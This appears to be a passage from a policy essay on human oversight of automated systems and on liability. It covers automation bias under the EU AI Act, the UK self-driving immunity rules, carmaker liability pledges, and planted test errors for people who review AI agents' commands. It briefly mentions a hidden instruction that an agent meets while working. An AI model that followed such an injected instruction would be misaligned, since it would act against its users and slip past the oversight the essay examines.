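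There is therefore no record of how the duties work in practice, and the wording on automation bias looks weak. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the supplier must make awareness of the bias possible, but the deployer controls the working conditions in which the bias arises. A regulator would also struggle to prove that bias had occurred, because many decisions have no known right answer. Awareness may not be enough anyway, since flawed advice misled even doctors with AI training in the Pakistani trial.

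Automation bias is also the only psychological bias that the Act names. The bankers and recruiters in the European Commission's own experiment did the opposite and overruled good advice, so a warning against trusting the machine could have made their decisions worse. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and to hold both suppliers and deployers accountable.

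Neither article protects the overseer from blame. A company that has provided training and a stop button may even find it easier to blame the person who failed to press it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that oversight failures are often outside the human's control, and recommends that British and EU law, when assigning responsibility, consider what each arrangement can achieve.

### Proof before reliance

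The AI Act assumes that a competent person with authority can catch a system's errors. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) disputes this. Of the 41 policy documents it surveys, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it. Green argues that research supports none of these approaches, because people are poor judges of when an algorithm is wrong. For example, police in London believed that facial recognition matches were correct about three times as often as they were.

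Green's larger complaint is that oversight rules make bad systems acceptable. Detroit's police used facial recognition that their chief said was wrong 96 per cent of the time. After a false match led to a man's arrest, the chief and the three companies behind the technology all blamed the investigators. Even if investigators had rejected nine in ten false matches and kept every true one, most of their suspects would still have been the wrong people, because out of 100 matches they would have kept four true ones and about ten false ones.

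The reasoning can become circular, as it did in a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court case. The court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in question because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But as Green observes, a score is useless unless it changes some sentences, and that is the influence that worried the court.

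Green would require an agency to publish a justification before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. The justification would have to include evidence that the agency's form of oversight works, and the agency could not proceed without public review and approval. This would shift the burden of proof from the official who oversees the algorithm to the leaders who chose it.

The evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff caught many of an algorithm's errors. An agency could also meet the new requirement with a flattering pilot study, much as the Nimrod safety case met its requirement on paper. Still, a pilot study is easier to verify than a promise of "meaningful" review because it produces a detection rate that outsiders can check.

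What counts as proof depends on the reviewer's purpose. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes many roles, including correcting errors, stopping the system in an emergency, giving reasons for a decision, slowing it down, protecting the dignity of the people it affects, and taking the liability. It criticises lawmakers for the "MABA-MABA" approach ("men are better at, machines are better at"), in which they respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a human without asking what that human can do. A reviewer needs considerable expertise to correct a decision but none to slow it down. A design that leaves the reviewer able only to take the liability makes that person a moral crumple zone.

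### Immunity for the person in the driving seat

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes the blame away instead. It covers only vehicles that the government has authorised to drive themselves. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act* explains that primary responsibility passes to an authorised company. The limits of the immunity are in *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the second part of the Act:

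| Situation | Is the user-in-charge immune? |
|---|---|
| The car runs a red light while driving itself | Yes |
| The car causes a crash just after the user takes over, and the user drives competently | Yes |
| The user ignores a demand to take over until the time allowed runs out | Usually not |
| The user leaves the car where it has stopped illegally | Not for the parking offence |
| The user tampers with the car to make it drive itself where it is not authorised to | No |
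| The user sets off in self-driving mode with an obviously dangerous fault | No, this is a separate offence |

The handover is the difficult case. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping gives a driver at least 10 seconds before the car begins to stop itself. If Britain chose 10 seconds, the slowest of those drivers would lose their immunity before they had taken the wheel, unless the car then broke certain conditions of its authorisation. In court, a user must also prove that the time had not run out, which will probably depend on data the company holds.

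George McGee would have had no immunity in the Key Largo crash, because Autopilot needs a driver's supervision. Marketing rules that take effect in Britain on 7 January 2027 are meant to help buyers distinguish systems that need supervision from those that don't, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

The immunity has been enacted but is not yet in force. In May 2026 the government brought into force the rules on permits for automated passenger services, as Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026) records. The Department for Transport expects the full Act to apply from the second half of 2027. Until then, nobody can measure how the immunity affects how people use these cars.

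### Carmakers that accept liability

Some carmakers have volunteered to take responsibility. Volvo's chief executive promised in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. Mercedes-Benz accepted responsibility for Drive Pilot, which it began selling in Germany in 2022. The system let drivers look away from the road on certain motorways, at first only in traffic moving at up to 60 km/h.

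A promise like this costs the company most where the machine performs worst, so the company has a reason to keep the machine out of those places. That result is desirable under Shavell's analysis, since the carmaker can restrict the system more easily than a driver can compensate for its faults. Tesla, which held drivers responsible, let them turn on Autopilot on roads that its manual excluded. However, regulators also imposed strict limits on Drive Pilot, so the comparison doesn't show that accepting liability made Mercedes more careful. Too few cars have come with such promises for anyone to test their effect on crashes.

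A company can also withdraw the product along with the promise. Handelsblatt reported in January 2026 that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class. Without such a promise, injured people may face a long lawsuit, as the plaintiffs in the Key Largo case did.

### Fewer cases and planted errors

A limit on how many cases a reviewer handles makes the employer pay to prevent fatigue, because the employer has to hire more reviewers or take on fewer cases. US law sets such a limit for laboratory staff who screen for cervical cancer. In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that overworked staff were missing cancers, and Congress tightened the law the next year. Federal rules now allow each person to examine at most 100 slides by eye in 24 hours.

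Support for a limit for reviewers of AI agents comes mostly from Turan's simulation, which assumed the fatigue that the limit was meant to relieve. Experiments with people are less encouraging. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, and Yan's participants did no better when they saw fewer requests. A limit may help a good reviewer stay attentive, but it doesn't teach reviewers what they need to know to judge a request.

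Planted errors show how much a reviewer catches. At many airports, software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they spotted it. The planted pictures also make targets less rare, which helps because people tend to miss rare things. In a study by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), volunteers searching cluttered images for a target object missed it 7 per cent of the time when half the images contained a target, and 30 per cent when only one in 100 did.

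However, planted images test only one step of a screener's job. In 2015, undercover investigators got fake weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, even though the screening agency was already using planted images.

An employer could plant harmless copies of dangerous commands among an agent's permission prompts, as Anthropic did once for each tester. If a reviewer handles 400 requests a day and one in 100 is planted, the employer has 50 results after two and a half working weeks. If the reviewer caught 40, their true detection rate is probably between 69 and 91 per cent. That is precise enough to distinguish the engineer from the salesperson, and it is the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce. There is no published trial of routine planting for people who review AI agents. Planting also puts reviewers under surveillance, and an employer that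 sees a low score may dismiss the reviewer when it should redesign the job.

### Time and authority to stop a system

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that human oversight is effective only if the person overseeing a system can tell when to stop it and has time to do so. They warn that bad design can leave people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent, and they propose spreading the work over several groups. In a hospital, a radiologist would correct individual AI reports, developers would look for patterns across many cases, and compliance officers could require the developers to retrain the system. The radiologist would then not have to catch faults that no single scan reveals. The paper came out of a seminar of researchers from several disciplines. It proposes a framework and does not report test results.

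Some systems move too fast for a person to stop them in time. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one way oversight can fail when many agents interact. Such a system has to pause automatically, and a person can then decide whether to resume. OpenAI has a similar rule that staff pause a training run when in doubt about an alert. The rule also protects employees from having to defend a personal decision to halt an expensive run. Without that protection, people may hesitate to use their formal authority. OpenAI has not published figures on how often its staff decide correctly.

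### Reviewing plans and automating small decisions

Another remedy is for the reviewer to set rules before the agent starts work. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles a research leader's email, dozens of messages an hour. Checking each message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and periodically reviewing overall patterns would be too coarse to protect what the leader cares about. The paper proposes that the leader first set rules on matters such as confidentiality and when the agent must stop and ask, then later inspect the agent's records and improve the rules.

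This is a philosophical argument, and the evidence from other sources is mixed. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions, though perhaps not for safety reasons. Setting rules did not help Yan's participants, but they chose from a crude menu of rules, so the result is weak evidence against detailed plans. A person reviewing a plan also cannot catch a hidden instruction that the agent encounters later, like the one in the supplier's note.

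Setting rules in advance may create a new burden. Baum and colleagues would hold the person who sets the rules responsible for what the agent does, even if that person is not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. They assign responsibility differently when a rule was badly specified than when the agent failed to follow a good one. But after an accident, the user who set the rules will be the easiest person to question, and may have to show that the rules were sound.

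Automatic handling of low-risk actions has performed better in testing than the other designs. In Anthropic's own experiment, auto mode stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did, though it is unknown how many harmless commands it also blocked. The developer's software makes most of the decisions in place of the reviewer, but the developer does not necessarily become liable for them. A user who must answer for an action they were never shown is in a worse position than one who at least saw a prompt.

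Deployers can avoid some of these decisions by limiting what an agent can access. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) includes this idea, known as least privilege, among its ten principles for managing agents. If an agent has no permission to delete customer records, nobody has to review such deletions. The burden falls on the deployer, which has to work out what access each task needs, and on users, whose agents can do less.

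### Whether immunity makes people careless

People who no longer have to pay for accidents may take less care. The no-fault insurance laws that many American states adopted from the 1970s offer an approximate test of this. Under these laws, injured people claim from their own insurer and have less right to sue the driver who hit them. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found that the laws increased road deaths, while Loughran (2001), in a study for the research organisation RAND, found no significant effect on fatal accidents or careless driving. These drivers were still steering, so their care could change the outcome, whereas a user-in-charge is not steering and the law does not expect them to watch the road.

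The earlier example of the engineer and the salesperson shows why blanket immunity can be a mistake. An engineer who loses nothing when a bad command goes through has no financial reason to read commands before approving them, and ten times as many bad ones get through. Under the lower penalty, the salesperson was already approving everything unread, so immunity changes only who pays. Immunity therefore does more harm when it covers people who could have caught the error than when it covers people whose care makes little difference.

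Lawmakers can pair immunity with narrow duties that the person is able to perform, as the British Act does. The user-in-charge must respond to a demand to take over, must not tamper with the car, and must not set off when it is obviously dangerous. A user who causes a death by breaking that last duty can face life imprisonment. American aviation has a similar arrangement. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the breach involved a crime or an accident. Regulators then learn about near misses that pilots might otherwise hide.

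A company could give reviewers the same kind of deal. They would not be liable for missing a real error, as long as they kept scoring well enough on planted ones. A large enough bonus for each planted error caught, as Yin, Su and Li propose, would keep the engineer reading even with full immunity. The salesperson would do badly on the planted errors, and the company would find that out before an accident.

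The reviewer's duties have to stay narrow. A general duty to "remain attentive" would address the worry about carelessness, but someone sitting for hours in a self-driving car would again carry the burden that the immunity removed. Someone else must be liable in the reviewer's place. If the reviewer is immune and the deployer's contracts exclude its own liability, the victim bears the loss, and neither the reviewer nor the deployer has a financial reason to prevent another.
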